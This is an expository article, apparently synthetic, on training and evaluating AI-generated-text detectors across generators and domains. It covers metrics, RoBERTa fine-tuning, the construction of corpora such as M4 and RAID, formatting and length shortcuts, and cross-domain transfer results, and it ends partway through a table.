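# Training AI-text detectors on many language models and many kinds of writing

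## What a text detector learns, and why its training data limits it

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Interest in detectors grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chiefly in education, peer review and the moderation of online platforms. Most detectors are classifiers. A developer collects texts known to come from people or from language models, then trains a model to tell the two apart. The collection covers only some generators (the language models whose output the detector must recognise) and some domains (kinds of writing, such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit answers or paper abstracts). Here, a source is one generator writing in one domain, so ChatGPT answering Reddit questions and ChatGPT writing paper abstracts are two sources. Detectors often do very well on the sources in their training data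 and badly on others, largely because of what training rewards.

### From text to label

A detector takes in a text $x$ and returns a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, higher for text that looks more like machine output. A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a label: machine-generated if $f(x) \ge \tau$, human-written otherwise. Suppose someone runs a detector on 100 machine-generated and 100 human-written texts and gets these counts:

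| | Labelled machine-generated | Labelled human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine-generated texts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 human-written texts | 5 | 95 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly (in this example, 175 of 200, or 87.5%). Precision is the share of its "machine-generated" labels that are correct (80 of 85, or 94%). Machine recall is the share of machine texts that it labels as machine-generated (80%), and human recall is the share of human texts that it labels as human (95%). The false positive rate is one minus human recall (5%). Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and machine recall (0.865), or balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls.

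Precision depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. With 1,000 human texts instead of 100, the same detector would flag 50 of them, and precision would fall to 80 of 130 flagged texts, or 62%, while accuracy would rise to 94%. The two recalls would not change, so they are safer to compare across corpora.

All of these numbers are for a single threshold, $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ moves texts from the left column to the right column, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine text. The best threshold need not be 0.5. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on held-back validation texts, which was 0.76 for one detector.

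AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual way to measure a detector without choosing a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. With 100 texts of each kind, AUROC is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs in which the machine text scores higher. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the detector's labels are useless. If every human text scores between 0.80 and 0.90 and every machine text scores above 0.95, AUROC is 1, the maximum, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every human text as machine-written.

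Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. On domains absent from training, their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.934 but gave 60% of human texts a score of 0.95 or more. They therefore also report the share of machine texts detected at a fixed, low false positive rate, typically 1%. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) use rates as low as 0.01% in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. A small test set cannot measure performance at that rate, which means one expected false positive per 10,000 human texts.

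### Fine-tuning an encoder

The standard way to build $f$ starts from an encoder, a language model that converts a text into vectors instead of continuing it. The usual choice is RoBERTa, from 2019. Newer models exist, but Shen and colleagues found that a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa performed about as well as, or better than, the specialised detectors published alongside recent benchmarks, as long as the training and test texts came from the same benchmark.

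Their recipe is short. A tokenizer cuts the text into words and word fragments, keeps at most 512 of them, and places a special marker at the front. RoBERTa computes a vector for every position, each one influenced by the rest of the text, and the vector $h(x)$ at the front marker serves as a summary of the whole. One added linear layer turns that summary into a score,

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big),$$

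where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then compares the score with the true label $y$ (1 for machine, 0 for human) through the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\,y \log f(x) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - f(x)\big).$$

A human text with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. After each batch of texts, an optimiser slightly adjusts all the parameters (125 million in the base model and 355 million in the large one) to lower the loss. This training takes little compute. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, used batches of 32 texts and a learning rate of 0.00005, and went through their English data once.

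This procedure doesn't specify which features of a text should count. Any regularity that separates the two classes in the training data lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with machine authorship. A feature that works in one corpus but not in general is a shortcut, and text length is an obvious candidate in the corpus that Guo and colleagues built. In its open-domain questions, ChatGPT's answers average 132 words and the human answers 35. In its Wikipedia entries on computer science, the human texts are longer, averaging 229 words against 208. A detector that learned from the open-domain questions to treat longer texts as machine-written would be biased toward the wrong answer on the Wikipedia entries. These averages don't show whether the detectors trained on this corpus relied on length.

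Zero-shot detectors need no labelled training set because they score text with the token probabilities of an existing language model, on the assumption that generated text consists largely of words that such models rate as likely. The simplest score is the average log probability per token. DetectGPT (Mitchell and colleagues) compares a passage's log probability with that of up to 100 slightly altered versions, since alteration tends to lower the probability of machine text more than that of human text. Binoculars (Hans and colleagues) measures how unlikely the text is under one model and divides this by how unlikely a closely related model's predictions are under that same model. These methods still need a threshold, and *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, notes that they typically use labelled data to calibrate it. They need very little of this data. In *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues,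 2023), log probability reached an F1 of 0.967 with ten labelled examples and 0.970 with the full training set. Fitting so little to the data also reduces the scope for overfitting. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), also on Chinese text, reports that the performance of zero-shot detectors varies across domains in a fairly consistent way, while each supervised detector has its own weaknesses.

### The objective, and the sources it leaves out

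Pooled training means training one detector on the combined texts of many sources, and its objective shows exactly where the data stop helping. Let $P_s$ be the distribution of labelled texts from source $s$: the generator's texts in that domain with label 1, and human texts from the same domain with label 0. Training looks for the $f$ that minimises

$$L(f) = \sum_s w_s \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad w_s \ge 0,\quad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

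This is an average loss over a weighted mixture. *WILDS* (2020), a general machine-learning benchmark for changes between training and test data, also describes the training data as a weighted mixture and treats the test data as a second mixture with different weights.

Developers seldom choose the weights $w_s$ deliberately. If every text counts equally, each source's weight is its share of the texts collected. In the English part of the corpus by Guo and colleagues, Reddit accounts for about 80% of the answers and the computer-science entries from Wikipedia for about 2%. A detector that scored every one of those entries at 0.5, no better than guessing, would add only about 0.014 to the average loss, which small gains on other sources could offset.

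If a source $u$ has weight zero, its term drops out of the sum. Suppose two detectors give identical scores to every text the training sources can produce and opposite scores to all other text. $L$ is the same for both, even if one correctly labels all the text from $u$ that the training sources cannot produce and the other mislabels all of it. The training data therefore give no basis for choosing the better detector.

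Real networks are less free than this. The same parameters process every text, so what a detector does on the training sources carries over to similar text elsewhere, and sometimes that is enough. How far it carries is something one has to measure. Theory offers only a loose guarantee, which Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, apply to detectors:

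$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(f) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{new}}) + \lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $d$ measures roughly how easily classifiers of the same type could tell the old texts from the new ones, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on both that a single classifier of that type could reach. When the new texts look very different, $d$ is large and the bound allows almost any error rate on them, even if the detector made no errors on its training sources.

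### Four things that change between training and use

"New text" covers several different situations, and they damage a detector in different ways.

When a detector is tested on a new generator, only the machine texts change. If the detector and threshold are fixed, human recall stays the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from machine recall. Volunteers who read answers for Guo and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often defined the central concept, proceeded step by step and closed with a summary. A detector that relies on those patterns has less evidence to use when a generator lacks them.

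A new domain changes both the human and the AI-written text, so a detector's recall can collapse on either class. Human-written Reddit answers differ a good deal from human-written paper abstracts, and a detector trained only on the Reddit answers has had no examples of formal prose labeled as human.

Text from one generator in one domain can vary with the prompt and the generation settings. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) asked their generators to answer some questions as if to a five-year-old and others in a formal academic voice, which gives quite different text from the same model. Hans and colleagues describe a "capybara problem", in which GPT-4 is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result looks very improbable without the prompt, so a detector based on raw probability classifies it as human. Sampling settings also affect detection.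 On news articles, the AUROC of the simple log-probability score averaged 0.83 when Mitchell and colleagues sampled from each generator's full distribution, and 0.92 when they restricted each choice to the most likely words making up 96% of the probability.

A change in the human writers is the easiest change to overlook. Kristanto and colleagues assume that human text is relatively stable over, say, several semesters at a university. That may hold within one university, but it fails badly across groups of writers. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which commercial detectors marked 48 to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-generated. Adding more generators to the training data does not add human essays by such writers. Recent human text is also hard to label. Shen and colleagues treat peer reviews as reliably human only up to 2022,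 because later ones may contain AI-assisted passages.

### Why the problem once looked solved

The early corpora left most of this variation out. In *TURINGBENCH*, Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) used many generators but only one domain. They collected 10,000 news articles, mostly about politics, and had 19 generators, all older than ChatGPT, write an article for each headline. The generators included GPT-2 and GPT-3. After cleaning, the corpus had 168,612 texts. Ready-made detectors averaged F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.60 on this material, while BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned separately for each generator, averaged 0.85. Crowd workers did little better than chance, with 53.5% accuracy on single articles and 51.3% when choosing between two.

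In contrast, the HC3 corpus by Guo and colleagues took all its machine answers from one model, ChatGPT, but covered five English and seven Chinese collections of questions. The English part contains 58,546 human and 26,903 machine answers. A RoBERTa detector trained on full answers reached an F1 of 99.8% on full answers, but only 81.9% on single sentences cut from the same kind of answers.

M4 followed later in 2023 and combined several generators, domains and languages in one corpus. It also included a small human test. Wang and colleagues drew 50 pairs of human and ChatGPT texts from each of the Reddit and arXiv portions, then separated the pairs so that annotators judged one text at a time. Six people with a background in language technology each judged 17 Reddit texts, and four of them judged 25 arXiv abstracts. Mean accuracy was 0.77 on Reddit, where individual scores ranged from 0.41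 to 0.94, and 0.72 on arXiv. A fine-tuned XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa, scored 0.996 on Reddit and 1.000 on arXiv. That a small classifier beat every annotator explains much of the optimism about detectors, since someone looking only at this comparison could reasonably have concluded that detection was a solved problem.

The comparison was uneven, though. The classifier's scores seem to come from the full test set of 1,000 texts per domain, because a score of 0.996 is not possible on 100 texts, so the human figures are much noisier. More importantly, the classifier had trained on roughly 2,000 texts of each class from the same source as the test texts, while the annotators relied on what they already knew about ChatGPT. The annotator who knew most about how such models generate text did best.

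Later work suggests that this kind of familiarity helps people a lot in detecting AI text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 specialists judged texts in their native languages with 87.6% accuracy over 16 datasets, mostly in the easier format of picking the human text from a pair. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five people who often write with language models was wrong on 1 of 300 articles.

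By 2025, the contrast between readers who couldn't recognize AI text and a near-perfect classifier no longer held, at least for experienced readers. The classifier's near-perfect results had always depended on testing it with text from the source it was trained on. In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuned detectors did about as well as guessing on some combinations of training and test source.

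## Assembling the corpus: human texts, generators, prompts and cleaning

Training a detector on many sources requires labelled texts from all of them. Machine text is easy to get because a model can generate more on request. However, human texts are extracted from web pages and PDF files, while machine texts come straight from a model, so a detector can learn to recognise how a text was collected instead of whether a human or a model wrote it. M4 is a useful example because its creators described in detail how they built it, and other researchers later examined the result.

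### Building M4

Wang and colleagues took their human texts from existing collections with clear licences. The English texts are Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, long answers from Reddit, paper abstracts from arXiv, and peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The texts in other languages are Arabic Wikipedia articles, Chinese answers to questions, news in Bulgarian, Indonesian and Urdu, and texts from a mixed Russian collection. They used 5,798 peer reviews and 3,000 texts from each of the other collections.

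The copy of English Wikipedia is from March 2022, before ChatGPT could have helped write it. Such help is common in newer text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) cites an estimate that language models helped write 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. But old text can cause problems too. M4's Russian collection draws on twentieth-century diaries and on texts from before and during the Soviet period, so a detector could separate some of it from machine text just by telling old Russian from new.

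For each human text, Wang and colleagues then gave the generators its title or question and asked for a text of the same kind, such as a Wikipedia article with that title. For peer reviews, two of the four prompts also included the paper's abstract. The human and machine texts therefore cover the same subjects. If the human texts were about chemistry and the machine texts about football, a detector could separate the classes by subject words alone.

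The six generators are davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, a commercial model from Cohere, and two open models, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz. Wang and colleagues describe using two to eight prompts per setting. But their breakdown, which omits GPT-4, lists only one prompt for 14 of the 25 combinations of English domain and generator, and for every combination in the other languages.

Every text was meant to have at least 1,000 characters, because OpenAI warned that its own detector had difficulty with shorter texts. Human texts were selected for length. For machine texts, either the prompt asked for a minimum length (250 words for Wikipedia articles) or open models were forced to generate a minimum number of tokens, which led some of them to repeat themselves.

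Their stated concern in cleaning was artefacts in the machine texts, such as repeated line breaks and bullet points. They then read 10 to 20 samples from each source to check that the model had not fundamentally failed, for example by answering in English when the prompt asked for another language. They used these checks to decide whether to keep a model, and checked individual texts only for length. This avoids hand-picking good examples but leaves bad ones in. The samples are also small, so a defect that affects 5% of a source's texts has a 60% chance of not appearing in 10 samples and a 36% chance of not appearing in 20.

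For each generator and domain, they used 500 human and 500 machine texts for development, the same number for testing, and the rest for training.

The parallel part of M4, in which machine texts have human counterparts, contains 147,895 texts in seven languages, of which 35,798 are human and 112,097 machine. M4 also includes more than 10 million human texts without machine counterparts. English accounts for 102,895 of the parallel texts and is the only language with all six generators. Arabic, Indonesian and Urdu have only ChatGPT, while Bulgarian, Chinese and Russian have ChatGPT and davinci-003, so researchers can't use M4 to test how well a detector handles BLOOMz output in Russian, for instance. All the ChatGPT and davinci-003 texts together cost $600, so money was probably not the main obstacle to wider coverage, at least for the OpenAI models. The two open models took about 2,500 GPU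 hours.

### What M4GT-Bench added

A year later, the same group extended M4 in *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), adding student essays as a sixth English domain and news in German, Italian and Arabic. They also used GPT-4 texts from every English domain to test detectors on a new and stronger generator. Coverage outside English remained limited. The machine-written German texts all come from ChatGPT, the Italian ones come from a single fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2, and the Arabic model Jais contributed only 100 texts.

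M4 had far more machine texts than human ones because several generators had answered each prompt. To balance the two, Wang and colleagues added 50,997 human texts, their largest addition, which brought the totals to 65,177 human and 73,288 machine texts. These totals exclude the student essays, which add another 16,272 human and 15,000 machine texts.

This fixes the balance but weakens the pairing. In the WikiHow part, 2,999 human guides have machine counterparts with the same title and 13,000 don't. Suppose five of those 13,000 are about beekeeping and none of the 2,999 are. The training data then contain no machine guides to beekeeping, so the word "hive" always comes with the label "human". If the extra texts are a random sample from the same source, gaps like this mostly affect rare subjects, and I don't expect them to matter much overall.

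Systematic differences between the paired and unpaired texts are more worrying. For Reddit, M4 used the answers users rated highest, so additional answers from the same forums will usually have lower ratings. The machine texts still respond to the questions behind the top answers. Cleaning can also introduce differences. Wang and colleagues removed stray commas from the added WikiHow texts and line breaks from the arXiv abstracts. They also removed references, web addresses and all paragraphs under 50 characters from the Wikipedia articles. Most section headings are that short, so headings become a sign of machine text if the machine-written articles keep them.

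### Other corpora made different choices

*MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the most generators, with 27 models from seven families, including OPT, FLAN-T5, LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT models. Its human texts come from ten datasets, which include Yelp reviews, BBC news, Reddit stories and paper abstracts. It uses three types of prompt. A continuation prompt gives the model the first 30 words of the human text, a topical prompt gives a subject or headline, and a specified prompt also names the outlet or forum. Only the OpenAI models received the last two types, because they followed such instructions reliably, so most of the machine text in MAGE continues a human opening.

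*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how a model generates text. It starts with roughly 2,000 human texts from each of eight domains, including recipes, poetry and book summaries. Eleven models each wrote two texts per title, one by always taking the most likely next token and one by sampling at random. The open models did both again with a penalty on repeated words, which makes four decoding strategies. This gives 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones. Adding eleven altered versions of every text, with changes such as misspellings, swapped synonyms or look-alike characters, brings the total to over 6 million. These copies are useful for testing robustness, but they add no new subjects or human authors.

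*C-ReD*, the Chinese benchmark from 2026, has the newest models of the five: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and four others. It models its prompts on real use. For school compositions, it uses the actual instructions from China's college entrance examination. It also converts every human and machine-generated text into one plain paragraph without headings, bullet points or Markdown. This removes formatting as a cue, but anyone who uses a detector trained on C-ReD should first convert new texts in the same way.

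| Corpus | Generators (approximate release years) | Domains | Prompts | Texts | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 6 (2022–23) | 5 English, 6 in other languages | Title or question; 1 to 5 per setting | 147,895 | 24% |
| M4GT-Bench, English part | 5, plus GPT-4 for testing (2022–23) | 6 | Mostly as in M4 | About 170,000, plus GPT-4 texts | 48% |
| MAGE | 27 (2021–23) | 10 datasets | Continuation, topical, specified | About 447,000 | 29% of training data |
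| RAID | 11 (2019–23) | 8 | Title in a fixed template, for chat or non-chat models | 523,985, or 6.3 million with altered copies | 3% |
| C-ReD | 9 (2023–25) | 5, plus Traditional Chinese news | Templates modelled on real use | 128,610 | 10% |

The four older corpora stop at models from 2023, and none of the five includes a model from 2026. Someone who wants to detect text from current models has to generate new text but can still use the corpora's human texts and prompts.

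### Class balance

The low human shares in the table look alarming, but imbalance has a predictable effect that one can correct. Let $\pi$ be the machine share of the training data, and let $p_M(x)$ and $p_H(x)$ be the probabilities of text $x$ among machine and human texts. A detector that minimised the cross-entropy loss perfectly would give a score $f(x)$ with

$$\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = \log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_H(x)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

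The first term measures the evidence in the text, and the second is the same for every text. If 71% of the training texts are machine-written, as in MAGE, a text that fits both classes equally well scores 0.71. To treat the classes equally, one can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71 or give each human text more weight in the loss.

Real detectors deviate from this. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector on MAGE and found that the best threshold was 0.87. They attribute this to the class imbalance, which can explain only part of it. A threshold of 0.87 corresponds to odds of about 6.5 to 1, and the class shares account for 2.4 to 1. The rest may come from overconfidence, which is common in neural classifiers.

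Reweighting doesn't add variety, however. Voznyuk and Grabovoy counted 15,000 human and 15,000 machine abstracts in the released arXiv part of M4, but the files repeat each human abstract once per generator, so only about 3,000 of the human ones are different. A random split therefore puts copies of the same abstract in both the training and the test data. This didn't inflate scores much. Keeping all copies of a text on the same side of the split changed the average result across their ten datasets by only about 0.005. But a detector trained on these abstracts is still trained on far less human writing than 15,000 different abstracts would provide. Collecting more human texts solves this problem, provided that the generators also write on the new titles.

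### Line breaks and PDF residue

The best-documented shortcut comes from the same arXiv abstracts. Human abstracts in M4 still have the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the generators mostly returned unbroken paragraphs. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a double space in every human abstract and in only 2.2% of the machine ones. The problem spread to two later competitions that built on M4's data. In the arXiv part of one of them, SemEval-2024 Task 8, checking for a double space classifies 99% of texts correctly.

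That competition had 15,498 human arXiv abstracts, close to the 15,998 in M4GT-Bench. Wang and colleagues report removing line breaks from the M4GT-Bench abstracts. Either the competition files predate that step or the step didn't work as intended.

To test how well a classifier can do with such cues alone, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on 27 surface features. These include text length, average word length and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and line breaks, but not which words appear. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On M4's arXiv abstracts, the classifier scored 0.995. After they normalised the text by collapsing all whitespace to single spaces and replacing curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones, the score fell by 0.249 to 0.746. This drop is a direct estimate of how much formatting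 contributes to the score.

M4 reports a search for shortcuts that found none. The search used LIME, which deletes words to estimate how much each one contributes to a classifier's decision. Because LIME scores words, it can't reveal whether a classifier relies on the spaces between them.

A detector can use this cue only if its tokenizer preserves line breaks and double spaces. RoBERTa's tokenizer does, and RoBERTa scored 0.996 on the M4 abstracts. DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer discards them, and DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.687. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the difference to the tokenizer, but that explanation seems incomplete, because a simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.917 on the same abstracts. Their DeBERTa model therefore missed a lot of useful information in the words themselves, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned model might do better. XLM-R's tokenizer also discards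 line breaks, yet XLM-R classified M4's ChatGPT abstracts perfectly, so this cue probably doesn't explain that result.

RoBERTa detectors trained on the unnormalised arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on four other scientific datasets, the same as if they had given every text the same label. Normalising the training text took only a few lines of code and raised the average to 0.652, which is a large gain but still a poor score.

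One can also test a finished detector for this shortcut, even without access to its training data. Take $n$ machine texts and make two versions of each without changing a word: $x^H$, with line breaks, spaces and quotation marks in the style of the human texts, and $x^M$, with those of the machine texts. The average difference in score,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i^M) - f(x_i^H)\big],$$

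is zero if the detector ignores formatting. For a public detector released with the HC3 corpus, Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured between 0.20 and 0.27 on arXiv abstracts. For RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, it was close to zero. The effect ran in one direction. Human-style line breaks made machine text look human, but removing line breaks from human text changed at most 2% of correct labels. In practice, then, this shortcut leads mainly to missed machine text rather than false accusations.

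### Length

Setting a minimum length removes short texts but leaves very long ones in the corpus. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that human texts in the English part of M4 average 3,162 characters, while machine texts average 1,588. The medians are much closer, at 1,697 and 1,454, so a minority of very long human texts causes most of the gap. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens can't measure the full length of these texts, but it can still detect whether a text ends before the limit.

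Training a classifier on length alone shows how well length separates human from generated text. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's audit, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on M4's peer reviews and 0.64 on its arXiv abstracts, where 0.5 is chance. Dugan and colleagues deliberately left length uncontrolled in RAID to reflect ordinary use. Human texts there average 379 tokens, GPT-3 texts 186 and LLaMA 2 texts 404, so whether human or generated texts are longer depends on the source, as it does in HC3.

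Matching the lengths of human and machine texts during training helps somewhat. In a study of Kazakh text, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), length matching cut the false positive rate on 50-word human excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2% at a threshold of 0.5. Using a separate threshold for short texts, without length matching, cut it to 1.5%. Adding length matching to the separate threshold lowered the rate only slightly more, to 1.3%, and reduced recall on 50-word machine excerpts from 79% to 67%.

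### Refusals, loops and other failed output

Generators sometimes refuse a request, comment on the task or repeat one phrase until they reach the length limit. Such texts are correctly labelled "machine-generated", but they are easy to recognise and few people would submit them as their own work. A corpus with many of them makes detectors look better than they are. People who tried to tell M4GT-Bench's generators apart noticed that BLOOMz texts often ended in strings of numbers or a repeated "YES" or "NO".

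Dugan and colleagues revised RAID's prompts over several rounds to reduce this, then filtered out failed generations. *C-ReD* combined automatic filters for repetition, length and empty output with manual screening by experts. Researchers can check an existing corpus by searching for stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", measuring how repetitive each generator is, and seeing how much a detector's recall drops when the suspect texts are removed.

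Repetition is also an unreliable sign of text from newer models. On Self-BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, RAID's human texts average 7.6 and its GPT-2 texts 23.9. But the chat version of MPT, an open model from 2023, averages 5.4, so a detector that relies on repetition would tend to rate its texts as more human than the human ones.

### Topic mismatch

Pairing human and machine texts by title is the main way to keep a detector from using topic as a shortcut, but it works only if all texts that share a title go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, the detector will be tested on subjects that were in its training data. C-ReD makes this easy by storing each machine text with its prompt and the identifier of the human original.

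Testing for topic is harder than testing for length, because a classifier that uses words also picks up style. On two collections of ChatGPT-written abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that a classifier using formatting was almost useless, while one using word frequencies reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.99. They attribute this largely to a difference in average word length, which is a real feature of how ChatGPT writes abstracts. In a corpus with both paired and unpaired human texts, such as M4GT-Bench, one could compare the detector's recall on the two groups. If recall were clearly higher on held-out unpaired texts, that would suggest the detector relies on topic or on differences in cleaning.

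Pooling many sources also weakens some of these cues. In *MAGE*, the frequencies of dates and ordinal numbers differed noticeably between human and machine text when the data covered one domain and one generator. As Li and colleagues added domains and generators, the two kinds of text became more alike on this and other linguistic measures.

### Audits of existing corpora

Gritsai and colleagues conducted the broadest audit, which covered 17 collections, including HC3, M4 and MAGE. In one test, they replaced about 70% of the words in each text with synonyms and measured how far the text's embedding, its vector representation in a language model, moved. The score is the logarithm of the average movement of human texts divided by that of machine texts. A score of zero means that both classes moved equally on average, which they treat as a sign of quality. HC3 scored 0.264, M4 0.107 and MAGE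 0.094. Other tests shuffled sentences or compared the geometry of the embeddings. They concluded that every collection failed at least one test.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the tests have no clear pass mark and any real difference between human and machine writing would also move the scores away from zero. A corpus could score perfectly only if the two classes were indistinguishable on these measures, which would then be useless for detection. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's approach is more informative because it changes the formatting but not the words, and so isolates a feature unrelated to authorship. However, it covers only ten English datasets of scientific text. RAID also reports formatting artefacts, such as numbered lists in generated recipes, and estimates that their effect on detection was small.

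Research on fake-news detection, which has similar problems, suggests the same kind of simple check. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) uses classifiers given only metadata and treats their success as a reason to distrust the benchmark. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) explains that the usual random split into training and test data can't reveal a shortcut because both parts contain it. It recommends also testing on a separate corpus and controlling for length.

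A detector trained on a clean corpus can still do poorly on other datasets. Across their ten datasets, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no significant relationship between how well surface features separated human from AI text and how much performance fell on other datasets (rank correlation −0.16). Ten datasets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result suggests that reliance on surface features is only one of several reasons detectors fail on new sources.

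## Measuring how a detector trained on one source transfers

Researchers train a separate detector on each source and test every detector on all the sources, because they can learn little about why a detector fails from a single pair of sources. They usually vary either the domain or the generator and hold the other fixed, so that a failure has fewer possible causes.

### The transfer matrix and the accuracy gap

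The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training source and a column for each test source. Diagonal cells give results for detectors tested on the source they were trained on. The matrix below comes from the M4 experiments by Wang and colleagues. Each row gives results for a RoBERTa detector trained on human and davinci-003 texts from one domain. Each cell shows accuracy followed by machine recall, in percent.

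| Trained on | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | **99.6** / 99.8 | 47.8 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 54.0 | 56.7 / 0.0 |
| WikiHow | 46.4 / 87.4 | **99.4** / 99.8 | 58.6 / 99.8 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 31.7 / 100 |
| Reddit | 42.8 / 40.2 | 88.1 / 88.4 | **93.6** / 100 | 52.4 / 4.8 | 91.2 / 96.2 |
| arXiv | 55.5 / 100 | 55.3 / 96.8 | 54.4 / 99.8 | **99.4** / 99.0 | 26.3 / 100 |
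| Peer reviews | 51.6 / 3.4 | 50.2 / 0.4 | 51.9 / 3.8 | 53.3 / 6.6 | **98.7** / 100 |

Accuracy is at least 93.6% when a detector is tested on the source it was trained on, and ranges from 26.3% to 95.0% on other sources. Detectors with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. On Reddit, the detectors trained on Wikipedia and on arXiv both score close to 50%. The Wikipedia detector finds almost no machine text but correctly labels about 98% of human text. The arXiv detector finds nearly all the machine text but also flags about 91% of human text.

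The peer-review column has a different baseline from the others. The precision and recall figures imply that only about 24% of its test texts are machine-generated, so a detector that labelled everything human would be about 76% accurate. The other four test sets are balanced, so the same detector would be 50% accurate on them.

Scores in the same row can differ because the detector transfers poorly or because some targets are harder. Wang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on GLTR features, which are based on how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. When trained on Wikipedia, again with davinci-003, it scored 90.3% on Wikipedia and 73.5% on WikiHow, a drop of 16.8 points. But the same classifier trained on WikiHow scored only 79.6% on WikiHow, so the change of domain accounts for just 6.1 points of the drop.

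Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, avoid this problem by comparing two detectors on the same test set. If $D_M$ is the detector trained on generator $M$, its accuracy gap on generator $N$ is

$$\text{Gap}_N^{D_M} = \text{Acc}_N(D_N) - \text{Acc}_N(D_M).$$

The definition also applies to domains, and the gap in the WikiHow example is 6.1 points. A negative gap means the detector trained elsewhere is more accurate than the one trained on the target. Since the gap is a difference in accuracy, it still depends on the threshold, and it can look small only because the target's own detector is weak.

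### New domains

For davinci-003 text on Reddit, RoBERTa scores 44.6 points lower when trained on Wikipedia than when trained on Reddit. ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that another model has replaced, drops only 7.3 points, to 87.9%.

Wang and colleagues name Reddit as the best training domain and arXiv and peer reviews as the worst. They attribute the poor transfer from arXiv and peer reviews to the very specific style of academic writing. Averaged over the four other domains, RoBERTa trained on Reddit scores 68.6% on davinci-003 text and 85.4% on ChatGPT text, the highest of the five training domains on both, but ELECTRA transfers best from Wikipedia, with 77.7% on davinci-003 and 94.9% on ChatGPT. The arXiv result also depends on the generator. RoBERTa trained on arXiv averages 47.9% on the other domains with davinci-003, but 78.9% with ChatGPT, second only to Reddit. The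 human abstracts come from the same collection in both cases, so their academic style can't be the whole explanation.

RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's WikiHow guides scored 18.3% on a balanced test set of Wikipedia articles by ChatGPT and people, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector must rely on a cue that separates the two classes in opposite directions in the two domains to be wrong that often, as length does in parts of HC3. The experiment doesn't identify which cue RoBERTa used.

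*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar comparison on harder material. It used paper abstracts, news, creative writing and Yelp reviews, with machine text from GPT-3.5, PaLM-2, Claude-instant and Llama-2. Much of the machine text was paraphrased, deliberately misspelled or mixed with other text. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa.

| Trained on | Abstracts | News | Creative writing | Yelp reviews | Average on the other three |
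|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | **100.0** | 75.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| News | 68.4 | **99.9** | 71.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
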